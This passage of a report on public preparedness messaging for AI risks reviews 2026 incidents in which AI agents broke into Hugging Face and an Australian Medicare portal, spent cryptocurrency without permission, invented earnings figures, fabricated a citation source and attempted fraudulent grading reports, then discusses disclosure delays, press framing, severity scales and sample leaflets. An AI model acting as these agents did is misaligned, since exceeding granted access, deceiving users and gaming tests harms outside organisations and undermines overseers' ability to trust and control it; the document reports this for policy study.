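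METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore did not cover the signals that OpenAI missed in May and June, although OpenAI disclosed them itself.

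### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI's agents also got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, and admitted in October that its response had been "not good enough". *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'*, a partisan American account in The Western Journal that draws on The Atlantic, reports that the agents tried to enter the databases of at least three other government agencies. It also reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, indicated in testimony that Australian officials would probably never have known if the company had not told them.

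If Kwon is right, the delay mattered more than it did at Hugging Face, which had found the intruder itself. The Australian government could not investigate or warn anyone until OpenAI disclosed the incident, so it was as dependent on the company as Pennsylvania's officials had been on Metropolitan Edison.

The Western Journal says the models hacked into "Australian government records in its Medicare database". A reader can't tell from this whether the records concerned individual patients, who might need to watch for misuse of their details, or were only statistics, which would require no action from the public.

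### Breaches at other developers

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, Reuters reported a fourth incident. Over several weeks, Meta and Google separately disclosed breaches that had occurred during their own tests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed incidents months after they happened.

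Separate announcements make it hard for the public to see whether incidents are related. Someone who reads about a different company every week or two may reasonably think that AI systems have begun escaping everywhere, even if several of the breaches had the same cause. In a joint notice, the companies could have said which incidents shared a cause, which organisations had been told and whether anyone else needed to act. But the quickest company would have had to wait for the slowest, unless each published a short notice first and they explained the connection together later.

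### How long the public waited

Outsiders sometimes told the public about incidents before the AI company did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how, on 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a little-used German wiki. OpenAI had known about the episode. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company explained that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after others had reported it.

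On 16 September OpenAI introduced a procedure for disclosing misalignment and published six cases. *Self-generated prompts & deception* (Financial Express) gives the dates OpenAI discovered them. A month later the company's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The table compares a few of these with the earlier cases.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
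|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Agents enter the Medicare portal | June | By September | By 9 October |
| Agents post on a German wiki | Spring | Before September | 4 September |
| A model uses an exposed key and invents earnings figures | By 25 May | 25 May | 16 September |
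| A model spends from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| An agent in training contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September |

The delays had different causes. OpenAI took months to notice the payment from the cryptocurrency wallet, and better monitoring would have helped with that. It found the invented earnings figures by 25 May but took another 16 weeks to disclose them, a delay that a publication deadline would have helped with.

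Any OpenAI employee can report a case under the company's new procedure. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify another organisation, have no deadline, so the public may wait longest to learn about incidents that affect outsiders.

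Some later disclosures were faster. OpenAI published the chatbot incident within five days. It published an incident of 6 October, in which a model used to grade tests tried to submit fraudulent reports, within ten days. But the speed of these disclosures doesn't indicate how many incidents remain unpublished. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing and security. He alleges in the complaint that the company had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators there had been more than 80, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The allegations are unproven, and the incidents in the larger count were not necessarily all successful attacks.

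According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately notified dozens of organisations about intrusions, some involving employees' personal data, and that most had not become public. OpenAI rejected the claim that it systematically neglected safety and said the suit singled out one company for a problem that all large developers have. It is letting independent researchers examine some of its internal systems, though it can withhold material.

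### How the story changed in the press

News organisations gave OpenAI's September disclosure very different headlines. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described the cases in general terms, while ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* made them sound like escapes, though several were much less dramatic. In one, a model correctly identified the lakes above a certain size, but the user wanted a source, so the model uploaded a file to the internet and cited it. The Indian Express, apparently describing the same case, said the model could not find the information and tried to cheat.

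OpenAI warned that its six reports did not show how often such behaviour occurs. Headlines like "six more" still encourage people to keep count. A rising count means that the danger has grown only if systems are misbehaving more often. The count can also rise because the company looks harder for misbehaviour or publishes more of what it finds.

Coverage of the Hugging Face breach also shifted as outlets focused on different parts of the story. On 20 July, before anyone had publicly connected the agents with OpenAI, *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* (Paganini, 2026) could report only that an autonomous agent had broken in. Ten days later, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) focused on the four other services. Its headline doesn't mention that the agents had only read from two of the four accounts, or that OpenAI had found no comparable break-in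 elsewhere. After the August report, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) stressed the company's missed opportunities. None of these accounts is false, but someone who read only one would have learned about an unknown attacker, a spreading attack or a careless company, depending on the article.

Some retellings get the facts wrong. Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026) blamed a series of breaches, including the one at Hugging Face, on tests run with a single outside contractor. OpenAI's technical report places the Hugging Face incident in OpenAI's own research environment, and Dubach notes that OpenAI had called the contractor's incidents separate. The error matters because a company can stop using a contractor more easily than it can secure its own systems.

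### "Rogue", "swarm" and "accident"

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) defines rogue AI as systems that act outside human control or pursue goals people didn't intend. That definition covers both a model that hides a mistake and one that destroys humanity, so a reader who sees "rogue" in a headline about uploaded files can't tell from that word how serious the incident is.

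Critics of the word "rogue" can also point out that it implies rebellion or malice. OpenAI said its models were trying to solve the evaluation, and a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Forlini reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests automated graders may have rewarded successful cheating in earlier training. If so, the agents were doing what their training had encouraged, and calling them "rogue" misplaces the blame.

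Milder words such as "accident" can also mislead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of AI "accidents", and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a similar phrase. The attack was accidental in that nobody at OpenAI ordered it, but the agents took many steps that looked deliberate. In the cryptocurrency case, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission to spend the money, and the model then spent it. Such reasoning may not fully explain why a model acts, but it makes the payment hard to call an accident.

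"Swarm" has changed meaning as people have repeated it. Hugging Face's notice used it for thousands of automated actions and for the short-lived computing environments in which they ran. Later reports used it for a group of agents acting together, which OpenAI's technical report calls an "agent collective". Readers would learn more from "about 700 agents" than from either term, though they would still need to know that these were copies of a few models rather than 700 different systems.

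Loose use of the word "rogue" can make misuse of AI look like misalignment. An Axios report reposted in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026) described a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from South Korean bank customers. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* called this an attack by "rogue AI agents". The confusion wouldn't change the advice bank customers need, but it might lead a legislator to support the wrong law.

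### Rehearsing the aftermath

The Axios report of 9 October was mainly about how AI companies prepare for a catastrophe. It said executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios in which a large incident, most likely a cyberattack, cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. They did not define "major", so it will be hard to judge whether they were right.

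According to Axios, the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies thought new regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. They expected a public revolt and pressure to shut AI down. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios that "are not treated as inevitable".

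Other sites soon reported the prediction in stronger terms. PJ Media's *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident" Is 'Inevitable'* (2026) said that all AI leaders agreed a major incident was inevitable, although Axios had attributed this belief only to many of them and OpenAI had rejected the word "inevitable". PJ Media also said that several companies were cooperating on the exercises, a claim that does not appear in the Axios text. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* quoted OpenAI's statement, so its readers could see the disagreement.

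Hawaii's false missile alert showed that rehearsals are sensible. But a household without water would need to hear from its water company and local officials, and Axios describes no plans for helping them. Its report relies largely on unnamed insiders and may have left such plans out. If it is accurate, it supports the complaint that developers communicate about risk with governments in mind, even when they are rehearsing a scenario that households would have to live through.

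### Severity scales and incident databases

Several organisations have proposed ways to record AI incidents so that the public doesn't depend on headlines. The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor introduced in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021), collects public reports of harm. It follows the example of aviation, where airlines and regulators learn from shared records of accidents and near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers reports of incidents from news articles.

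These databases can help researchers find patterns, but they miss what companies and journalists don't publish. They could not have included the Medicare intrusion in July because almost nobody knew about it. A database that companies had to report to could be more complete. The new state laws in the United States move toward requiring such reports, though the reports stay confidential.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) provides a basic scale of severity. A "hazard" could plausibly lead to harm, an "incident" causes harm, and a "serious incident" causes grave harm, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A "disaster" disrupts a community so badly that it may be unable to cope without outside help. Only serious incidents and disasters resemble the emergencies for which households store water.

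A scale based on harm would rate the Hugging Face break-in fairly low, because the agents reached limited data and the company recovered. That would miss the main reason for concern, the failure of several safeguards. INES counts failed layers of protection as well as harm, and an AI scale could report the two separately, as in this illustration.

| Event | Harm to outsiders | Failure of control |
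|---|---|---|
| A fraudster uses a cloned voice to take a family's savings | Serious for the family | None, because the system did what its user asked |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Limited | Severe |
| A model hides a mistake in a summary | Slight | Moderate |

Two ratings would take longer to explain than one, but they would show the public which incidents have hurt people and which are mainly warnings for developers and regulators. A company that rates its own incident has an interest in a low number, and an independent body may not have enough evidence to rate it in the first few days. As with Fukushima, a later correction could look like a new disaster, so whoever assigns the early ratings should mark them as provisional.

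OpenAI labels some incidents "critical", including an agent's unauthorised download of 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. The data came from a statistics site, but people could easily fear for patients' medical records. OpenAI also uses "Critical" as a capability threshold, so the same word can describe what a model did or what it might be able to do. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. They could begin by using different words for incidents and capabilities.

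### When delay protects people

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the supplier first and the public later, so that engineers can fix it before attackers learn of it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lists circumstances that can justify publication, including the supplier's permission, evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, and a supplier that doesn't respond. A hacked organisation may also need time to remove the intruder, who could destroy evidence or move elsewhere after reading the announcement.

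Neither reason usually requires keeping the whole event secret. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July without naming the software its agents had used to reach the internet. It waited a week to name the product, which gave the supplier some time to work on the flaw.

Most of the long delays in 2026 had causes other than security. OpenAI had not noticed some of its June incidents, and it decided that the wiki posts did not need disclosing. Security can justify a delay only until the exposed system is repaired, so anyone who gives that reason should be able to say which system is still exposed, who is repairing it and when they will publish.

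Investigators can take months to find out how an attacker got in, but people need to know much sooner whether they are affected. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, for example, ministers could tell claimants that payments were continuing without revealing anything useful to the attackers.

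## What a preparedness message about advanced AI should contain

A message written before any attack has to cover more than one sent afterwards, because its readers don't yet know what they will need to ask. After an attack, most claimants want to know whether their payments are continuing, and a minister can tell them. The experiments and past emergencies support including eight things in a preparedness message.

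| What to include | Evidence for including it |
|---|---|
| What could happen to the reader | Fear appeals changed behaviour when they stressed the reader's own risk, but not clearly when they stressed only severity |
| How likely it is, and how soon | People interpreted words such as "unlikely" more accurately when a number appeared beside them |
| What nobody knows yet | Admitting uncertainty only slightly reduced trust in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues |
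| What to do now, and why it works | Fear appeals had larger effects when they said that the recommended action works |
| What to do during the event | People understood longer phone alerts better, because these had room for full guidance |
| Where official updates will appear | People look for confirmation before they act, and in Hawaii many had to wait 38 minutes for it |
| What the government and companies are doing | In the Cabinet Office survey, 84% thought it important for the government to share its plans |
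| When the advice will be revised | People who knew that an estimate was uncertain kept more confidence when it got worse |

A short message can't give all eight items equal space. The actions and the source of updates should come first, since readers can use them without knowing anything about AI. The other items mostly affect whether people take the message seriously and still trust the speaker afterwards.

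Likelihood is the hardest part of the message to write honestly. British officials have published a range of 5–25% for destructive malware in a water company, and a leaflet about that attack could include it. Nobody has a comparable figure for a loss of control. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* collects personal estimates. Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Evan Hubinger thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. These estimates describe different events, and only Hubinger's covers a set period, so a writer can't average them or print one as the probability.

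The International AI Safety Report describes the risk of losing control of AI in words rather than numbers. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the report called this risk unusually ambiguous and found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. A message could use that assessment if it gave the date, February 2026, because the break-in at Hugging Face came later.

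People also want to know what others will do. In the same Cabinet Office survey, 54% felt uninformed about national plans for large emergencies. For AI, a writer has to separate what organisations could do from what they have promised. Zhang and colleagues explain that a developer can cut off access to a model that is causing an emergency. Google did this on a small scale in February 2024, when it paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Companies that rent out computing power can also stop a system from using their machines. The Russian technology site iXBT.com (2026) reports that three American agencies published a guide in October 2026 advising developers to isolate affected systems, notify everyone affected and disclose incidents publicly where appropriate. The guide only makes recommendations, so a leaflet that said "AI companies will tell you" would promise too much.

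### General advice or advice about AI

Most of what a household can do about an AI-enabled attack also prepares it for a storm. According to Westminster Brief, Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the government's household plan helps people to prepare "regardless of the cause of the emergency". The booklet Kent Prepared likewise gives one set of actions for before, during and after an outage of electricity, water, gas, phone or internet.

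*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to favour general preparation, arguing that plans for one predicted scenario rarely work well for others. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease spread by people without symptoms, as Covid-19 was. American planners once based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism. Governments' plans are far more complicated than a family's, but a family also can't know which attack to expect, and stored water helps after any attack that cuts off the water supply.

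General advice is weakest against deception. The Kent booklet tells people to check with a friend or relative if an email or text from them "seems strange". A good imitation of a daughter's voice may not seem strange, and someone who has never heard of voice cloning would have no reason to check. General advice is also of little use to people who let an AI agent read their email or make payments, because until recently few people had one.

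A council should build on general preparedness advice and mention AI only where knowing about it would change what people do. A writer can test this by deleting "AI" from the draft. Advice on a power cut stays the same without it, but advice on cloned voices needs to explain that AI can imitate a person's voice.

People are entitled to know that AI makes some attacks easier, whether or not it changes what supplies they should buy. This is the strongest argument against this rule, and hiding the information would look bad later. A web page linked from the leaflet can explain it to anyone interested. A separate AI leaflet would have to compete for public attention, and even the general advice gets little of that. In the Cabinet Office survey, only about 4% of the public remembered seeing preparedness advice about cyberattacks or phishing.

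### What to tell the public about each kind of risk

A new AI capability affects households when criminals use it, or when something people relied on stops being reliable. A message about voice cloning can therefore say that a familiar voice no longer proves who is calling. The test scores can go in the technical report.

| Subject | In a public message | Only in a technical report |
|---|---|---|
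| Capabilities | Which services could fail, or which familiar signs people can no longer trust | Model names, test scores and conditions, capability thresholds |
| Misuse | How a fraud or attack would reach the reader, how to check, and whom to tell | Which safeguards criminals got round, and how well new ones work |
| Misalignment | That systems sometimes act against their makers' intentions, and whether the reader has to do anything | Training methods, monitoring failures, the model's written reasoning, how often it misbehaved |

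Neither preparedness messages nor technical safety reports should include working attack code or instructions for making a weapon, because these are information hazards. If someone started an epidemic with AI's help, the public advice would cover symptoms, hygiene and staying at home. Investigators would need to know how AI was involved, but patients would not.

### A cyberattack that stops payments and power

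Northmere Council, the invented authority whose waterworks were attacked earlier, might send this to every home:

> A cyberattack could cut off electricity and card payments for several days. We cannot say whether or when one will happen here. For each person, keep nine litres of drinking water and three days' food that needs no cooking. Add a torch, a battery radio and some cash. If someone at home relies on electrical medical equipment, join the free Priority Services Register so that suppliers know. Listen to Radio Northmere, 95.2 FM, for updates during a power cut. A failed card payment does not mean your money has gone. We review this advice every April.

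The message includes water because a long power failure can stop the pumps. It gives the amount in litres because most people who told the Cabinet Office they had three days' supply turned out to have too little. In the second sentence, the council admits that it has no forecast. The message leaves out the 5–25% range for the attack on a water company, which would look more informative but is for a different event.

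The sentence about medical equipment could be dangerous if readers took it to mean that the company would keep their power on, because being on the register doesn't guarantee this. A longer version should tell people who use such equipment to ask their clinic how long its battery lasts and where they could go when it runs out.

The council has left out which flaw attackers might use and which control systems are exposed, because those details are for the electricity company's engineers. It has also said little about its own plans. It could say where it would open a rest centre, but only after arranging one. If there were room, it could also include the Kent booklet's advice for the outage itself, such as using torches instead of candles and saving the phone's battery.

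### A call in a relative's voice

The second message has to mention AI:

> Criminals are already using AI to copy people's voices, so a caller who sounds exactly like your granddaughter may not be her. Criminals can fake the number on your screen too. If a caller asks for money or a code, hang up, even if they are crying. Ring your relative on the number you already have. If they don't answer, ring someone else in the family. Agree a family password tonight and keep it off the internet. If you have sent money, ring the number on your bank card at once.

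Readers can tell from the word "already" how soon to expect fake calls. The message gives no probability because a household doesn't need one here. The instruction is the same for real and fake calls, so people don't have to decide which they have received. If the granddaughter really is in trouble, hanging up and ringing back takes a minute or two.

The message includes "Even if they are crying" because a frightened grandparent will find it hard to hang up. The password comes after ringing back because people can forget a password or give it away, though it helps when the relative really has lost their phone. The message leaves out advice to listen for odd pauses or a metallic sound because those clues may disappear as the technology improves, and someone who heard none might then trust the call.

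A technical report for banks would cover how much recorded speech it takes to clone a voice, which products criminals use, and how often detection software is wrong. A bank that identifies customers by voice needs all of this to decide whether to stop.

Fraud of this kind is also well suited to a national campaign. In *Why We Need a 'Truth Campaign' for the AI Era*, two former Federal Trade Commission lawyers, Laroia and Slaiman (2026), propose one modelled on the American anti-smoking campaign that tobacco companies paid for under a 1998 settlement. Settlements with technology companies would fund it, after victims were compensated, and voice-cloning scams are among the harms they say it should cover. They point out that the companies have little financial incentive to tell customers to be sceptical.

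The funding idea is good because it would pay for advice without letting the companies write it. However, the lawyers note that a legal remedy usually has to address the harm in the lawsuit. A case about chatbots and children could pay for lessons in schools, but probably not for advice on power cuts. The comparison with smoking also has limits. The lawyers credit new laws as well as the tobacco campaign, so it's hard to say how much the advertising achieved on its own, and "don't smoke" is simpler advice than anything in the message above.

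### An AI agent outside its developer's control

The third message is the hardest to write, because most readers can do so little:

> AI systems sometimes do things their makers did not intend. In 2026, some broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Experts disagree about how likely a complete loss of control is. You cannot shut down such a system yourself, though its maker may be able to. If one disrupts services here, use your three-day supplies and follow Radio Northmere, 95.2 FM. Distrust instructions that reach you only through a chatbot or a forwarded message. If an AI tool acts without your permission, stop using it and tell its maker. We will review this advice every three months.

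"During tests" keeps the second sentence from suggesting that an attack is under way. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* explains that OpenAI's agents got around restrictions, while Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to badly configured tests. That difference matters to regulators, but the message leaves it out because it doesn't affect what a household should do. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. Those organisations need dates and technical details, and their customers need to be told only if their own data was involved.

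The message says only that the maker "may" be able to shut the system down, because an agent that had copied itself to other computers might be out of reach. It also says that the reader can't shut it down, which some writers would leave out for fear of discouraging people.

The message should still offer whatever real help exists, so that readers don't avoid the subject. The most useful help is probably a source of information that people already know. Awareness of the UK's Emergency Alerts rose from 63% in 2025 to 74% in 2026, according to the Cabinet Office. In September 2025 the government included the address of its Prepare website in a test alert sent to phones across the country (Parallel Parliament, *Emergencies*, 2025). People could thus learn both what a real alert looks like and where to find advice.

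The second thing to offer is a way to report problems. Someone whose AI agent has sent emails or moved money without permission should stop it, cancel its access to their accounts and tell the company. Such reports could reveal problems in products already on sale, though the public can't detect what happens inside a developer's laboratory. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses governments partly on whether official complaint channels cover AI and whether the public can get official AI risk advisories. A council needs to find out which agency accepts such complaints before it prints a leaflet, because people would feel more helpless if nobody handled their reports.

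Neighbours can also prepare together. According to IBTimes UK, the "Be Ready" campaign encourages them to exchange contact details and discuss how they could help each other in an outage. This means someone will check on people who live alone, though it won't restrain an AI system.

### Political action without recruitment

Political action is one of the few ways ordinary people can help prevent a loss of control, and campaigners recommend it. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* warns that describing only the danger leaves people hopeless, and suggests telling them they can write to their elected representatives. A column in The Progressive calls on readers to ask theirs, "What is your plan for an AI catastrophe?"

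Anyone could reasonably ask that question, whatever they think of AI. But the column then urges readers to demand that Congress stop overriding state AI safety laws, which takes a side on a disputed policy. A council that copied that demand into its leaflet would be recruiting people to a political cause, and residents who disagreed might ignore its advice on water too.

A public body can tell people how to take part without telling them which side to take. It might write "The government is consulting on AI safety rules until 30 June, and anyone can comment", but not "Tell your MP to support a pause", which belongs in a campaign. The governance assessment also covers whether there are public consultations on AI and an official account of how the government handled the comments. Without such an account, people who comment can't tell whether they had any effect.

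Even neutral political information should be on a separate page from the emergency advice, so that someone looking for a water collection point doesn't have to read about a consultation first. Campaigners can link to a council's preparedness advice, but the council shouldn't count petition signatures as evidence that its leaflet worked.

### Who should speak

Many people would doubt a message signed only by the government. In a Young Foundation survey of 2,000 British adults, 52% would not trust the government to be transparent about its actions in a crisis, and only 36% expected its support afterwards (Civil Service World's *Survey shows low public confidence in government’s crisis capabilities*). A message signed jointly with others is therefore safer, and the best signatories depend on the subject.

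The council and the electricity company could sign the message about power cuts, and local doctors could pass it to patients with medical equipment. Banks and the police see the most fraud, so they should send the message about cloned voices. The message about AI agents should come from national officials and independent scientists who have seen the developers' evidence, because a council can't check it. Developers should supply the facts and contact their customers directly. Few people trust developers, so their signature on a household leaflet would probably do more harm than good.

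Local organisations can reach people who ignore official accounts. A RAND newsletter on hurricanes notes that officials may issue evacuation orders in the wrong language or through the wrong channels, and that some residents don't trust the messenger. Sussex Resilience Forum's booklet *Preparing for an emergency* (2025) is available in other languages and formats, and Horam Parish Council has put it on its website. The Sussex and Kent booklets share some of their text, which takes little effort and gives neighbouring areas the same advice with local contact details.

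The "Be Ready" campaign has signed up more than 500 charities, businesses and other organisations to distribute its material. Charities that represent people in insecure housing and people who use food banks also helped develop the guidance. A food bank volunteer who knows a family can't afford spare tins can suggest free steps instead, such as writing down phone numbers.

More messengers also mean more chances of contradiction. A Russian government document planning lessons in safe AI use for citizens supports a common programme on the grounds that fragmentary and contradictory information weakens people's protective responses (rzn.info). The organisations should agree on the core wording and on who speaks first. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes how emergency responders did this for social media by writing standard procedures together. Israeli and Jordanian responders tested one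 across their border in a simulated earthquake. According to the paper, the response to AI incidents is roughly where emergency use of social media was before it had written procedures.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis in advance, which they say would cost relatively little. They found that no British body had clear responsibility for working out what government would need in an AI crisis. Until one does, whoever writes the third message can't tell readers who would be in charge.

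### When to revise the advice

Advice on power cuts changes slowly, so a yearly review is enough. The council could review its advice on voice fraud every six months. The message on AI agents needs a review every three months because the systems and the rules change faster. If a review finds that the advice still holds, the council can update the date and say that nothing has changed.

Some changes can't wait for the calendar. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that planners agree in advance on signposts, meaning developments that would make them revise their plans. For a household message, the signposts might be these:

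- criminals begin imitating relatives convincingly on live video calls
- a reporting service changes its name or telephone number
- investigators find that an AI agent has disrupted a service the public uses
- tests show that many readers have misunderstood an instruction

A new model with a higher test score wouldn't be on this list unless it changed what people should do. Printed leaflets should contain only what is likely to stay true for years. For the rest, they should give a website, and a telephone number for people who don't use the internet.

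### How to test a message

The writer should first test the message on about a dozen people who resemble the intended readers, including some who find reading difficult. If someone pauses at "supplier" or asks whether tinned soup counts as food that needs no cooking, the writer can fix the wording in minutes. The Cabinet Office tested its first preparedness survey in a similar way. According to its *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2025 technical report*, respondents talked through their reactions as they filled in the questionnaire. The researchers then revised it, tried the new version on 813 people and found nothing more to change.

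Next, a larger group should read the revised message and answer questions about it. Standards for warning symbols provide a pass mark. In its *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol*, the International Institute for Information Design cites a draft American standard that requires at least 85% correct answers. The international standard accepts 67%. The American draft also allows at most 5% critical confusions, which are mistakes that could put someone in danger, such as reading a prohibition sign as permission.

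Many safety signs fall short of these marks. *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* tested 22 signs on factory workers. Thirteen reached 67%, but only five exceeded 85%. In *A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension*, "No smoking" was the only sign to reach the higher mark. A 1982 study by the American standards agency now called NIST found that people often misidentified the symbols for radiation, biological hazards and lasers, although these had been in standard use for years. Officials can't assume that people understand a warning just because they have seen it many times.

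The questions should be open, because people can guess the right answer from a list. The American standard dropped multiple-choice testing in 2022 as outdated, according to In Compliance. The factory study did use multiple choice, so its workers may have understood even less than their scores suggest. For the three Northmere messages, the council could ask:

| Message | Question | Correct answer | Critical confusion |
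|---|---|---|---|
| Power and payments | Your father uses an oxygen machine. What will the register do for him? | Tell suppliers that he may need help | Guarantee that his power stays on |
| Cloned voice | Your daughter rings in tears from an unknown number and needs £500. What do you do first? | Hang up and ring the number you already have for her | Ring back the unknown number |
| AI agent | Your phone sounds an Emergency Alert telling you to stay indoors. What do you do? | Follow it | Ignore it as a possible fake |

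Each message would need several questions, but this table shows only the one most likely to expose a dangerous mistake. For example, the third message's warning about chatbots and forwarded messages could make people distrust genuine alerts.

Small tests can't reliably show whether a message has passed. If 85 out of 100 readers answer correctly, the true share could be anywhere from about 77% to 91% (the 95% Wilson interval). If 340 out of 400 do, the range narrows to about 81% to 88%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of people would make the dangerous mistake, the council would need to test about 60 readers and have none of them make it.

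Nobody has shown that 85% is the right mark for a leaflet. The International Institute for Information Design accepts that some symbols are very unlikely to reach it, and the message about AI agents may also fall short because it covers more unfamiliar ideas than the others. If it does, the council should cut ideas from the message before lowering the mark. The council could tolerate some readers forgetting how often it reviews the advice, but it shouldn't relax the 5% limit on dangerous mistakes. Even a message that passes would leave up to 15% of people with a wrong answer, so they need someone to ask.

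The last step is to find out what people did. In the 2026 Cabinet Office survey, 56% of those who remembered seeing preparedness advice, and where they had seen it, said they had acted on it, which is only about 13% of the public. By contrast, the Met Office says its surveys after Storm Éowyn in January 2025 suggest that 99% of people in the red warning area knew of the warnings, and that 95% of those took action. Both results rely on self-reports, and a violent storm is much harder to ignore than a leaflet. Still, the gap suggests that officials should have the advice ready to send again when a threat is close.

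Northmere could ask residents how many litres of water they have and whether they have agreed a family password, both before the leaflet arrives and six months later. It should ask the same questions in a similar area that received no leaflet, because news of an attack could lead people to prepare even without one. Practice calls like those in the household trial proposed earlier would test how people respond to cloned voices better than a questionnaire would.

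### Outcomes that no message can prepare people for

Storing water and making other preparations would not help if AI killed everyone, so people who expect that outcome may find this advice pointless. Only prevention would help, and it depends mainly on developers and governments.

A loss of control need not be total or permanent, however. An agent might disrupt hospital computers for a week before engineers isolated it, and patients would need much the same help as after any other cyberattack. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, includes loss of control among the emergencies that the US government should be able to detect and plan for. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, also treats it as something governments and developers can prepare for. Nobody knows how likely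 recoverable incidents are compared with irreversible ones, but storms and power failures already justify most of the household advice either way.

Three days of supplies help only if somebody restores services soon afterwards. Mengesha and colleagues drew up 28 AI crisis scenarios and 65 capabilities a government might need, such as shutting down a model or coordinating with other countries. They have rated 13 of the capabilities so far. In some loss-of-control scenarios, they rated 12 of the 13 as indispensable, meaning that a failure in any one could defeat the whole response. Existing institutions seemed better able to improvise after a cyberattack or a biological attack. The team made the ratings itself, with at most two per capability, and calls the numbers illustrative. If they are roughly right, a family could follow all the leaflet's advice and still be left waiting for help that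 the government can't yet organise.

Preparedness advice might also make people complacent about prevention, if they come to think of loss of control as another kind of power cut. The experiments on AI messages didn't test this. A council can reduce the risk by stating the limits of its advice on the web page that explains AI's part in emergencies:

> These supplies can help if services fail for a few days, but they would not protect you if people permanently lost control of an AI system. Preventing that depends mainly on AI developers and governments. You can read below what they have promised to do and what they have not yet decided.

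The council would have to keep that list accurate even when it is short. Some readers will be alarmed that nobody has decided who would be in charge, but they can ask a candidate about it at the next election.
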